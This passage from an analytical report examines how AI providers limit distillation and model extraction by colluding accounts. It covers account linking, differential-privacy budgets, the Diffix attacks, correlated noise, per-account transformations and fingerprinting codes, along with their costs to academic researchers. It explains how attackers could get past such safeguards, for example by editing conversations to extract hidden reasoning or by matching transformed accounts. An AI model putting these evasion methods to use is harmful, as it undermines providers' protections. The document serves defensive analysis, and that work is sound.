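False links can easily outnumber true ones, because most pairs of accounts are unrelated. Suppose one principal controls three of the 40 accounts in the running example and the other 37 are independent. Only three of the 780 possible pairs are linked. A test that recognises 90% of linked pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 2.7 true pairs and 7.8 false ones on average. It would classify about 99% of all pairs correctly, but about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

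A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the chance that a flagged pair is linked from 26% to about 97%. But evidence about researchers is rarely independent. Two honest groups may share a network address, a research topic and a habit of running experiments overnight because they are in the same department.

In a programme of this size, a person could review all ten or so flagged pairs. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly flagged one pair in a million would produce 500,000 false links. Large services have to start with rarer evidence, such as a payment card used by several accounts, and compare only those accounts.

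Group caps make some missed links tolerable. If each cap is low enough for five accounts to pool everything safely, linking only has to find coalitions of six or more. This is a considerable advantage because each pair of accounts offers a chance to detect the coalition, and six accounts form 15 pairs while two form only one.

Linking accounts is much less useful against real colleagues. Two professors can e-mail each other their results without leaving a trace on the laboratory's server, and if they divided up the questions in advance, their queries might look like two unrelated projects. Buyers of other people's conversations are just as hard to detect. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the logs foreign developers have bought came from legitimate accounts. An operator that correctly treats those accounts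 as unrelated will not detect that their logs are being pooled.

### Auditing a claim about coalitions

An operator that relies on an assumed coalition size can at least state it and let others test whether the service withstands coalitions of that size. In a preprint on document retrieval, Burnat proposes an audit for collusion in which the operator declares the largest coalition it intends to withstand.

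Suppose an operator claims that even five colluding accounts face a combined ε of 3. An auditor could open five accounts, plant a known document in half of the test runs, and use all five accounts to guess whether it is there. Apart from the small failure term δ, differential privacy requires that

$$\text{detection rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false alarm rate}.$$

If ε = 3 and the attack gives false alarms in 1% of the runs without the document, it should detect the document in at most about 20% of the runs with it. If it detects the document in 40% of those runs, over enough runs to rule out luck, the operator's claim is false. A rate within the 20% limit is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because a better attack might still exceed the limit.

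The audit can't establish whether real coalitions are as small as the operator declared. If the operator declares five accounts but one principal holds 20, the service can pass the audit and still fail in practice. By the square-root rule, four times as many accounts would roughly double ε to 6. If the service gives exact answers, its protection could fail completely once the coalition held enough of them.

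If a laboratory publishes the declared number, outsiders can judge whether it is plausible, but attackers also learn how many accounts to open. The laboratory might therefore prefer to disclose the number only to the auditor.

### Anthropic's measures of October 2026

Anthropic has applied some of these ideas to protect Claude's hidden reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

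Developers who use Claude through its programming interface receive this reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with their next message, so that Claude can continue from it. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, users could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier conversation. On Anthropic's newest models, the server now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If any have changed, it returns an error, or ignores the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option.

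Anthropic began with new accounts, where it found the most abuse related to distillation. The check covers every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 for several other models, including Claude Opus 5.5. An operator can't safely exempt older accounts for long, because a principal may already own some or buy them.

On four of the models, a related rule limits pooling by allowing only the account that produced a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, to use that reasoning. If an unlinked account sends the reasoning back, the server drops it and continues without it. Anthropic says this makes it harder for distillers to continue saved transcripts in new accounts after a ban.

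This rule automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's cloud. It treats all other accounts as separate, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess which ones belong together. Honest customers have a reason to register their accounts together, because linked accounts can continue each other's work. A joint query budget would discourage them from doing so, since every link would reduce their allowance.

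A laboratory could protect activations in a similar way only while they stayed on its server. It might give Leila a reference to stored activations that only her account could use in later calculations. But if she downloaded the activations themselves, she could give them to anyone.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the other measures include usage caps, account bans, charges for blocked queries and a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Charging for blocked queries raises the price of each successful one. If a service blocked nine requests in ten and charged for all of them, the 150,000 answers in the running example would cost $15,000 instead of $1,500. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts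 linked to distillation campaigns.

Anthropic's stated false positive rate of below 0.1% is for the classifier that screens requests, according to The Tribune. If that rate applied equally to everyone, a researcher who sent 10,000 honest requests could expect fewer than ten wrongful blocks. The rate does not measure how often Anthropic links or bans innocent accounts, and the company is not known to have published a figure for that.

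The claimed fall of 90 to 99% applies only to Claude's hidden reasoning, since The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens" than before. Distillers can still collect ordinary answers. The figure also doesn't separate the effects of the bans, the classifier and the new rules on reasoning, so it can't show how well linking accounts works.

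Anthropic produced the estimate itself and can count only the extraction it recognises. If distillers found a method it doesn't know about, or bought transcripts from other users, the fall would look larger than it was. But the company says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. If so, the measures affected a great deal of use, though this doesn't establish how much of it was distillation.

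OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement in a test, where automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for one success, up from about two. That would discourage someone with a single account, but a coalition with 25,000 accounts could make 500,000 attempts at 20 per account, and would succeed about 1,000 times unless OpenAI stopped it first. OpenAI also investigates coordinated attempts, but the average success rate doesn't measure how well those investigations work.

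RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (September 2026) argued that technical measures alone are unlikely to change the incentives behind distillation, even if they make it much more expensive or the copies much worse. The paper predates Anthropic's announcement of its results, but a developer willing to pay ten times as much could still find a smaller amount of data worthwhile.

### Sharing information between providers

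Even a global budget can have gaps when several companies sell access to the same model. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each seller kept its own count, a principal could collect a full allowance from each. The automatic links described on Anthropic's help page connect accounts within one company's service, and the page doesn't describe any between the same customer's Amazon and Google accounts. To protect a secret inside the model, the budget would have to cover access through every seller.

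Different models usually need separate budgets. Activations from a GPT model reveal little about Claude's weights, so counting a researcher's queries to both models toward one limit would restrict her for no good reason. Distillation is an exception, because a developer can train one model on answers from several others.

Providers can also share evidence about who is behind an account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun exchanging information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The report relied on people familiar with the matter.

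A shared payment card or network address could reveal a principal who keeps only a few accounts with each provider. If he has four accounts at each of three companies, each company can find at most six pairs of accounts, while the three could find 66 by pooling their records. Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links an honest researcher to a distillation campaign and the others act on its warning without checking the evidence, she could lose access to all three companies' models.

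## Answers designed to be worth less when pooled

An operator that links accounts or sets a cap for an assumed coalition has to guess who works together. It can avoid guessing by changing the answers so that collecting them from several accounts gains little. It can add the same noise to everyone's answers, or give each account answers in a form that is incompatible with other accounts' answers. It can also mark the answers, which doesn't reduce what a coalition learns but may reveal who leaked them.

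### One stored answer for everyone

If a service adds fresh noise to each account's answer, a coalition can average most of it away. If the service instead draws the noise once per question, stores the noisy answer and gives it to every account that asks, averaging doesn't remove the noise. For example, if the true answer is 50 and the stored answer is 57, the average across 25 accounts is still 57.

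When a question is repeated, an operator can't do better than to send the earlier answer again. *Adaptive Privacy of Sequential Data Releases Under Collusion* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers a data handler who answers requests from several parties one at a time. The handler sets two limits for each answer, one on what it reveals to the party that receives it and one on what all the answers so far reveal together. Suppose Leila asks a question, and Bob later repeats it with the same personal limit. The handler has the same problem as before plus the limit on the total, so Bob's answer can't be more useful than Leila's. A copy of hers is just as useful and adds nothing to the total leakage.

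The operator still has to recognise when two questions are the same, and it has to generate the noise safely. Diffix, a commercial system, had trouble with both.

### The attacks on Diffix

Diffix sits between analysts and a database and adds noise to the counts they request. Its designers said it could answer unlimited questions while keeping the data anonymous. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed how to extract private facts from it.

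A question to Diffix is a list of conditions, such as "male", "aged 37" and "lives in postcode 48828". Diffix adds two random numbers to the answer for each condition, each with a variance of 1, so the noise in this answer has a variance of 6. It generates one number from the wording of the condition and the other from the condition and the exact set of people who match the whole question. Neither number depends on who is asking, so a coalition that repeats a question gets the same answer every time.

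Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Bob has HIV, and knows five other facts about him that together fit nobody else in the database. The attacker asks how many people without HIV share four of those facts, and then how many of these people differ from Bob on the fifth. If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the groups are identical. Most of the noise Diffix adds is then identical too and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, leaving a variance of 2. If Bob doesn't have HIV, he is only in the first group, so Diffix generates different noise for the two groups and the difference has a variance of 12. A large difference therefore suggests that Bob doesn't have HIV. The attacker learns this mainly from the noise, because the true counts differ by at most one person.

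One subtraction gives weak evidence, but the attacker can get more by rewording the questions, because Diffix generates fresh noise when a condition is worded differently, even if its meaning is the same.

On an artificial dataset that suited the attack, Gadotti and colleagues inferred the private fact with 89.4% accuracy from five known facts. On four real datasets, a second attack that needed weaker assumptions worked on at least 93% of the people and was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, using a median of 304 questions per person. A faster version targeted 55.4% of the people and was right 91.7% of the time, using at most 32 questions each. The attacker needed only one account, and Gadotti and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of questions would not have prevented this.

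Diffix failed because its noise depended on the private records and because it let analysts reword questions as often as they liked, so the attacks on it are not a general argument against storing answers. A differentially private service could store its answers too, but it would draw noise in a way that hides each record. It would also count every reworded question against a privacy budget, so it could not promise unlimited questions.

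If a laboratory added noise to activations, its server could easily recognise an exact repeat of a sentence and return the stored answer. Adding a comma, though, might barely change the activations and still bring fresh noise, so a coalition could average out the noise over many near-copies of the sentence. Storing answers would make pooling less useful, but the laboratory would still need a limit on the total.

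### Answers of different accuracy

A laboratory might want to give more accurate answers to groups it has vetted more thoroughly. Suppose Leila's group gets an answer with noise of variance 1 and Bob's gets one with independent noise of variance 4. If they share, they can take four fifths of Leila's answer and one fifth of Bob's. The variance of the combined answer is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{1}+\frac{1}{4}} = 0.8,$$

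so together they know more than Leila was supposed to know.

The laboratory can prevent this by building Bob's answer from Leila's. If v is the true value, it gives them

$$\text{Leila: } v + Z_1, \qquad \text{Bob: } v + Z_1 + Z_2,$$

where Z₁ has variance 1 and Z₂ is independent with variance 3. Bob's noise still has a variance of 4, so his answer is as accurate as before. But Leila learns nothing about v from it, because she could have produced an equally informative answer herself by adding random numbers to her own. Together they know no more than she does alone.

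If ten groups have Bob's level of access, the laboratory must give them all the same answer. If it drew a separate Z₂ for each group, the groups could average their answers and reduce the variance to 1.3, well below the 4 the laboratory intended.

*Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) shows that an operator doesn't have to plan the levels in advance. Suppose a third group arrives later and should get an answer with a variance of 2. The laboratory adds two thirds of Leila's answer to one third of Bob's, then adds fresh noise with a variance of 2/3. The new answer has the right accuracy, and any coalition of the three groups still knows only as much as its best-informed member. The laboratory can also promote Bob's group by giving it Leila's answer, which reveals no more than if the group had received that answer from the start. The laboratory has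 to store the earlier answers, because it needs them to build new ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, call a system collusion-resistant if the answers given to any coalition S together satisfy differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon_S = \max_{i \in S}\, \varepsilon_i.$$

If three groups have ε values of 0.5, 1 and 2, their combined ε is then 2. With independent noise, the general bound is their sum, 3.5.

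An operator could also stay within the maximum by releasing the answer in instalments. The least trusted group would get one noisy answer, and each more trusted group would get an additional one to average with those the group below received. But Wang and colleagues show that this can lose accuracy. With Laplace noise, a common choice in differential privacy, the average of five equal instalments has five times the variance of a single answer with the same total ε. Building the less accurate answers from a more accurate one avoids this loss.

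This works only with some kinds of noise. Andersson and colleagues prove that it works for Gaussian, Laplace and Poisson noise. Wang and colleagues give a test for whether suitable extra noise exists and a method for calculating it. They find suitable extra noise for a type of whole-number noise often used for counts, but prove that none exists for the discrete Gaussian, a whole-number version of the bell curve. An operator that rounds its noise to whole numbers could therefore lose the protection against collusion.

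### When the questions differ

The collusion-resistant property covers only groups that ask the same question. If Leila and Bob ask different questions, they can still combine their answers, as with the two salary totals that revealed Dodd's pay. Each question leaks at most the largest ε allowed for it, but these leaks add up across questions.

The method would therefore suit a fixed collection of data. A laboratory could calculate the activations for 100,000 published sentences once and release them at three levels of accuracy. No group would gain from another group's copy unless that copy was more accurate than its own. The method would not suit a researcher who wanted to test her own sentences, because each one would be a new query. The database system *DProvDB* has the same restriction, because it applies its correlated noise to views chosen in advance.

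Taylor and colleagues' method also works when the questions differ. The handler takes all earlier answers into account when choosing the next one, and reuses what it has already revealed if that helps. In tests on real data, the method reduced total leakage with little or no loss of usefulness. But the calculation requires the joint probabilities of the database, the new request and every earlier answer. Nobody knows these for the weights of a large language model, although a hospital might be able to estimate them for a small table of diagnoses.

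Their method also needs a limit on the total. Once earlier answers have used up that limit, a new answer can only repackage what the handler has already released, unless the handler raises the limit.

### Giving each account its own version

An operator can also make answers from different accounts hard to combine by giving each account its answers in a different form. Suppose a model represents a sentence by the numbers (3, 7). Leila's account gets them in reverse order, as (7, 3), while Bob's gets them doubled, as (6, 14). Leila can still train a classifier to recognise false sentences, because all her data is in the same form, but the classifier won't work on Bob's data.

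Dubiński and colleagues combined such transformations with growing noise in B4B, their defence for image encoders. Besides affine transformations, which scale and mix the numbers, they tried shuffling the numbers, adding constants, and converting them into strings of zeros and ones.

These changes reduced accuracy only a little for an honest user with a single account. A classifier that sorted photographs into ten classes was right 90.41% of the time with the original numbers, 90.24% after an affine transformation and 88.78% after conversion to zeros and ones. The conversion was the hardest to undo, even when two accounts had 10,000 pictures in common, so an operator that wants the strongest protection against pooling has to accept a larger loss of accuracy.

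Dubiński and colleagues tested two publicly available encoders, SimSiam and DINO, which return 2,048 and 1,536 numbers per picture. They assumed the attacker wants to copy the whole encoder and can send any pictures, while honest users each work on one fairly narrow task.

Without noise, an attacker could undo an affine transformation of 2,048 numbers by sending the same 2,049 suitably varied pictures from two accounts, which gives enough equations to solve for it exactly. The noise makes this harder. Dubiński and colleagues also argue that matching becomes impractical with many accounts if the attacker matches each one to the next. However, the attacker could match every account directly to the first, using the same pictures each time, and would then need only one conversion for each additional account.

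### The cost figures in ADAGE

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies the same approach to graph neural networks, which work on items joined by links, such as research papers with shared authors. The defence divides the items into communities, or closely connected clusters. It tracks how many communities an account's queries have covered and distorts the answers more as that number rises. It also transforms the answers differently for each account.

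Xu and colleagues tested four types of network on six datasets. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's design but not its weights and has his own data of the same kind. Their figures for false accounts come from a narrower test, with one type of network, affine transformations and a dataset of 3,025 papers in three classes:

| Accounts | Computing time to match them | Accuracy of the stolen copy |
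|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 hours | 53.8% |
| 5 | 2.12 hours | 59.5% |
| 10 | 4.28 hours | 66.8% |
| 20 | 6.15 hours | 70.7% |

According to Xu and colleagues, stealing the model takes about 162 times as much computing as training one from scratch when the attacker uses two accounts, and about 1,107 times as much with twenty. They conclude that this removes the incentive to use false accounts.

The ratios are large mainly because the model is tiny. Dividing the hours by the ratios gives a training time of about 20 seconds. Matching twenty accounts takes one night on the same equipment, which would hardly deter anyone who wanted the model. A leading language model takes far more computing to train, but the computing needed to match two accounts depends on how many numbers each answer contains and how many answers the accounts have in common, so the ratio for such a model could easily be far below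 one. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the data needed to train a model from scratch, and avoiding that cost is often one reason to steal a model.

The stolen copies became more accurate as the number of accounts grew, whereas B4B's tests on ordinary photographs mostly showed the opposite. A copy reached 87.3% accuracy without a defence, but only 32.0% with the defence and one account, about as good as guessing among three classes. With twenty accounts, the attacker recovered about 70% of the difference, although he also used more of his data in that test. One possible reason is that each account covered fewer communities and so got less noise. In B4B's tests, the attacker had a fixed total of queries to divide, so each extra account left fewer for copying.

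The need for shared queries may be a more useful obstacle than the computing time. To match accounts well, the attacker had to send about 80% of the papers he had, or roughly 726. Stealing an undefended model took only 226. If a laboratory strictly limited queries, matching would use up much of each false account's allowance.

Xu and colleagues apply the transformations only to embeddings (the numbers inside the network that represent an item) and to two-dimensional maps of them, not to class probabilities. A language model's output scores have the same limitation, because a researcher has to know which token each score belongs to. Activations could be protected this way more easily.

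### Why shared noise and separate versions conflict

If an operator combined the two approaches by storing one noisy answer for everyone and then transforming it for each account, the stored noise would make the transformation much easier to undo.

Suppose each answer is a single number, and the stored noisy answers for two sentences are 11 and 3. A principal's first account gets them unchanged. His second account's transformation doubles each number and adds 3, so it gets 25 and 9. The two answers differ by 8 in the first account and by 16 in the second, so he can tell that the second account's numbers are doubled. Doubling 11 gives 22, but the second account got 25, so the transformation must also add 3. He has found the exact rule from two sentences and can now combine everything the two accounts receive.

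If the service instead drew fresh noise for the second account, it might return 24 and 13. The same calculation would suggest multiplying by about 1.4 and adding about 9, which is wrong. He would need many more shared sentences to get close to the real rule, but he could then use it to reduce the noise by averaging the two accounts' answers. The operator must therefore choose between making averaging useless and making the accounts hard to match.

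Reusing noise within a single account doesn't cause this problem, as long as the operator draws the noise separately for each account. In ADAGE's tests, an attacker who repeated each query up to 200 times gained almost nothing, but 1,000 repeats improved the stolen copy. Xu and colleagues suggest preventing this by giving the same query the same noise every time.

Separate versions also stop honest collaborators from combining their results. If Leila and Bob study the same model from different universities, they can't merge their activations or check each other's saved data, and another researcher can't merge their published datasets. Leila and Bob could work out the conversion by sending the same sentences from both accounts, but attackers would do the same, so the laboratory couldn't tell from the queries whether they were collaborators or attackers.

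The laboratory could give an approved joint project one transformation for all its members. It would then have to decide who may work together, and the transformation would offer no protection if a member was dishonest. Shared or correlated noise avoids this difficulty because everyone's answers stay in the same form, so honest colleagues can compare them directly.

### Marking answers so that a leak can be traced

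A transformation unique to one account also identifies the source of a leaked file. If someone publishes activations in Leila's form, the laboratory knows they came from her account. But a coalition that converts everything into one common form can conceal the other accounts it used, and mixing the answers may hide the source completely.

Fingerprinting codes deal with this kind of mixing. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains them with the example of a film distributor who sends copies to reviewers. The distributor makes two slightly different versions of each scene, labelled 0 and 1, and gives every reviewer a different sequence of versions. If one reviewer leaks a copy, its sequence identifies them. If several reviewers work together, they can choose each scene from any of their copies, so the distributor needs a code that still identifies at least one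 of them.

Short codes don't work. Suppose a film has four marked scenes, each with a version 0 and a version 1, and two colluders have the sequences 0011 and 0101. By comparing copies, they find that the second and third scenes differ. They choose version 0 for both and release 0001. If another reviewer had 0001, the distributor would accuse an innocent person.

A secure code makes it very unlikely that the distributor accuses nobody or accuses someone outside the coalition. The standard result comes from Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2008), which *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) cites. For n users, at most c colluders and a chance of error η, the number of marked positions grows as

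$$c^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{n}{\eta}\right).$$

The code's length therefore depends much more on the size of the coalition than on the number of users. A code that withstands ten colluders has to be about 25 times as long as one that withstands two, and a code that withstands all 40 groups in the running example would have to be about 400 times as long. Doubling the number of users adds only a little length. The operator also has to choose c in advance, so tracing requires a guess about coalition size that the other designs avoid.

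A laboratory could mark activations by slightly changing some of the thousands of numbers in each answer. The marks can be combined with shared noise if they are much smaller than it, because averaging away the marks would leave the noise in place. The film example assumes that colluders can only choose between the versions they have, but with numbers they can also average, round or add noise of their own. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* describes robust codes that still work if colluders erase a limited fraction of the marks. A laboratory would have to test whether ordinary rounding erases more than that.

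Tracing also requires the laboratory to find a leaked copy. The laboratory could trace activations that someone published or offered for sale, but not files that a coalition kept on its own computers. A successful trace would identify the account but not who used it. In the UK Biobank case, people without approval had used colleagues' accounts, so a mark would have pointed first to the registered researchers.

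## What the controls cost legitimate academic researchers

Most people who would apply for access to a model's internals want to study the model, but the controls that slow down a coalition also slow them down. They wait for approval, ration their queries and sometimes run experiments that look like attacks. Other researchers can't apply at all. Evidence on these burdens comes from controlled data and commercial text services.

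### Waiting for approval

The European Commission's 2025 delegated act on access to platform data gives the national regulator up to 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on a researcher's application. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to rule on them. A researcher whose request the platform disputes could therefore wait about five months before any data arrives, though some decisions will come sooner.

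If researchers must wait 16 weeks for access, a laboratory that replaces its model every three months will have retired the version they asked about, whereas a hospital's old records would still be there. If Leila wants to know why that version gives a strange answer, its successor may no longer give it. A researcher on a one-year contract would also spend almost a third of it waiting. The delay does little to deter a principal who wants 15 accounts, because he can submit 15 applications on the same day and wait only once.

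Approved researchers can also lose time through no fault of their own. When participants' data appeared for sale in April 2026, UK Biobank closed its platform to researchers unconnected to the hospitals involved.

### Researchers who can't apply

Some legitimate researchers can't pass an identity check that takes others a minute. Someone without an original government document can't pass OpenAI's check, and an independent researcher has no signing official to support her application. A researcher in a country the developer doesn't serve can't get access with any document. Anthropic extends its ban on commercial access in China to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which can exclude a researcher who works for such a subsidiary in London.

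Enforcement can end access that people have relied on for months. Astera's *Anthropic усилила контроль доступа к Claude через VPN* reports that users in Hong Kong began to lose their accounts suddenly on 2 October 2026. They had reached Claude through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. The article relies on what users said and doesn't establish how many were academics.

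*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of what excluded researchers do. It looks in published research for unofficial services, which it calls shadow APIs. These services sell access to models like GPT-5 through their own credentials, ignore the developers' regional restrictions and don't disclose how they reach the models.

Zhang and colleagues began with papers from two 2024 AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with public code, 92 used a language model through an online interface, and 21 of those (almost 23%) used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same API addresses. By December 2025 they had found 17 of these services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The search could only find papers with public code, so 187 is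 probably too low.

Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Zhang and colleagues also point to high prices and payment barriers, and decline to treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself. Their study is therefore evidence about exclusion and cost, but it doesn't establish that anyone turned to these services because of a query limit.

### What unofficial access did to the results

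Researchers who used a shadow API may have studied the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted eight models on each of three popular services by sending a set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale, and in three more the match was unusually poor. Two services sold access to GPT-5 but returned answers that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

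Mistakes in the method probably don't explain this. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, so chance errors would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures. But one service that sold GPT-5-mini returned answers that looked like the larger GPT-5, so the mismatches weren't always downgrades.

The largest loss of accuracy occurred even though the fingerprint identified the correct model each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface, but about 37% through the three shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. A researcher could therefore have checked which model she was using and still published a badly wrong result.

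Shadow APIs can also distort safety research. An attack that writes the characters of a harmful request in reverse produced an average harmfulness score of 0.90 when the same model was reached through Google's interface, but only about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A study that used the shadow APIs would have made Gemini look safer than it was. The audit covered only three of the 17 services and did not repeat the experiments in the 187 papers, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions are wrong.

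Strict exclusion may also harm the developer. The shadow APIs resemble the proxy networks that sold Claude to distillers. An academic who buys access through such a network adds ordinary traffic that helps hide distillation, and the operator can keep her questions and Claude's answers. No comparable market in activations or gradients is known, so researchers turned away from an internal-access programme would be more likely to study an open-weight model or borrow a colleague's login.

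### Experiments that look like attacks

Anthropic's stricter checks since February on educational accounts and security research programmes also affect honest applicants. The company did not publish the share of these accounts that were fraudulent, and most users could be honest even if many distillers use such accounts. For example, if 1,000 of 50,000 educational accounts were fraudulent, a stricter check would burden 49 honest users for every fraudulent one.

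Researchers can also attract suspicion after they pass the check. According to Anthropic, signs of distillation include highly repetitive prompts and a huge number of requests on a few subjects. A controlled experiment can fit the same description. To find out whether one word changes a model's answer, Leila might send 2,000 sentences that are identical except for that word. Anthropic also looks for content that would be especially valuable for training another model. That should clear many academics, but probably not those who study how models reason.

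Honest users can now lose money when Anthropic's safeguards block their requests by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests its safeguards block, even when Claude produces no answer, and that the company admits to blocking some legitimate requests. At the claimed error rate of under 0.1%, wrongful blocks would add less than ten cents to the cost of 10,000 one-cent requests.

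A classifier that looks for attempts to extract Claude's hidden reasoning will probably make more mistakes with people who study that reasoning than with other users. If it blocked 5% of one such researcher's 10,000 requests, she would have 500 gaps in her data. The gaps would probably fall among the prompts that mattered most to her study, so the answers she did receive would not be a fair sample.

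A wrongful ban harms a researcher more than a blocked request does. Clubic reports that Anthropic has banned fraudulent accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. Such fast bans limit how much someone distilling the model can collect, but they leave little time to ask an account holder for an explanation.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms and enforcement made some researchers afraid to test models for flaws, because they might lose their accounts or face legal action. The paper drew on its authors' own experience and did not count wrongful suspensions. In at least one documented case, reported by Marcus and Southen in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2024, the image service Midjourney banned Southen after he published examples of images that closely copied films. He opened a new account to continue the project,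 and Midjourney banned him again. A wrongly banned researcher may therefore open new accounts as a Sybil attacker would, which makes the original ban look justified.

### Experiments that no longer work

Some safeguards affect research without blocking anyone. A researcher can test how context changes a model's reasoning by editing an earlier message and letting the model continue, but Anthropic's new check on edited conversations interferes with this. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make some of them. Researchers can also let the server discard the affected reasoning, but that changes what they are testing.

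For some models, the check exempts older accounts, so a new doctoral student may be unable to repeat an experiment that her supervisor can still run.

Shared transcripts cause a less obvious problem, because on some models the server drops reasoning that an unlinked account sends back. If Leila gives a transcript to Bob at another university and he continues it on one of these models from an unlinked account, he gets no error message. His result may differ from hers because Claude didn't have the earlier reasoning, even if her finding was correct.

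Hiding a model's reasoning from everyone is a larger loss to science. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is the likely reason Google's Gemini quickly stopped showing its reasoning, even though prominent early research had built on it. This is the newsletter's inference, not Google's explanation.

### How far 3,750 queries would go

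In the running example, a permanent global budget that protects the secret against all 40 groups leaves each of them just under 3,750 queries in total. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, interviewed AI researchers and examined published safety studies to find out what access they needed. They found that insufficient access often limited research and that needs varied greatly between fields. Their study is mainly about kinds of access, such as output scores or fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle how many queries are enough. Ordinary experiments give a rough idea:

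| Experiment | Queries | Share of the 3,750 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for false statements: 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences | 2,000 | 53% |
| The same classifier in three languages | 6,000 | 160% |
| Zhang and colleagues' medical test of one model: 1,273 questions, three times | 3,819 | 102% |
| Their safety tests of one model: 150 requests, four attacks, three times | 1,800 | 48% |

The last two used only text, so a limit on access to model internals would not have affected them. They suggest that a careful measurement of one model can take thousands of queries, partly because researchers repeat each question to see how much the answers vary. With 3,750 queries, a group could complete one modest study but would have few left to investigate a surprising result. A formatting mistake in its code could use up half the allowance.

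Researchers could save queries by developing their methods on an open-weight model first. This would catch many programming errors, but a method that works on one model can fail on another.

The limits would discourage replication more than new work. A group that repeats Leila's classifier study has 1,750 queries left for its own ideas, and it will probably get less credit for confirming her result than for a discovery. If the service returns exact answers, the laboratory could remove this conflict by not counting queries whose answers Leila has already published against the group's limit.

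Legitimate collaboration can resemble the behaviour that account linking is meant to detect. If two groups test the same sentences in the week before a conference deadline and exchange the activations, they look to the server like one principal with two accounts. If the laboratory then makes them share a single allowance without asking, they lose half their combined allowance for having worked together. The laboratory could avoid some of these mistakes by letting groups declare a joint project and keep part of the second allowance.

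### What the query log reveals

A developer can read the log that a server keeps to enforce a budget and learn what its critics are investigating long before they publish. It could then repair a flaw early, which would benefit the public, but the researcher might be unable to demonstrate the flaw to anyone else. The developer could also prepare a public rebuttal or look for a reason to end her access. None of the sources here documents such an abuse, but a researcher who depends on the developer for access has reason to worry about it.

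Publishing anonymously might not protect a researcher who criticizes a developer, because the developer could try to identify her from request metadata. Anthropic says it used such metadata to trace the accounts in DeepSeek's distillation campaign to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Other researchers may also be able to infer what she is asking, because one person's questions can affect another's answers. In statistical databases, protection against this is called analyst privacy. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2018) gives the example of competing companies that buy access to the same consumer data, and whose questions could reveal their business strategies.

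The simplest protection would be to answer each question independently of earlier ones. Dwork, Naor and Vadhan proved that a private system can do this accurately only while the number of questions is at most roughly the square of the number of records. Beyond that, it has to keep information from earlier questions. Their system limited what any single analyst could learn about the others' questions, but this protection weakened quickly if analysts colluded or one registered several accounts.

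Hsu and colleagues solved this by protecting everything the other accounts receive, taken together. Let D be the database, and let Q and Q′ be two sets of questions that differ only in what Leila asked. If A₋ₗ stands for the answers to everyone except Leila, the system must satisfy

$$\Pr[A_{-L}(D,Q) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A_{-L}(D,Q') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set S of possible answers. This is differential privacy with Leila's questions in the place of one person's record. Suppose a competitor holds nine false accounts as well as his own. Even if he compares all ten lists of answers, they would have been almost equally likely whatever Leila had asked.

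Their method works like a game between two programs. The first proposes an artificial database, and the second looks for questions that the database answers badly. Both choose at random and adjust their probabilities only gradually, and the second can't put too much weight on any one question. As a result, no single question has much influence on the final artificial database. Every analyst receives this database, and the few questions it still answers badly get separate noisy answers.

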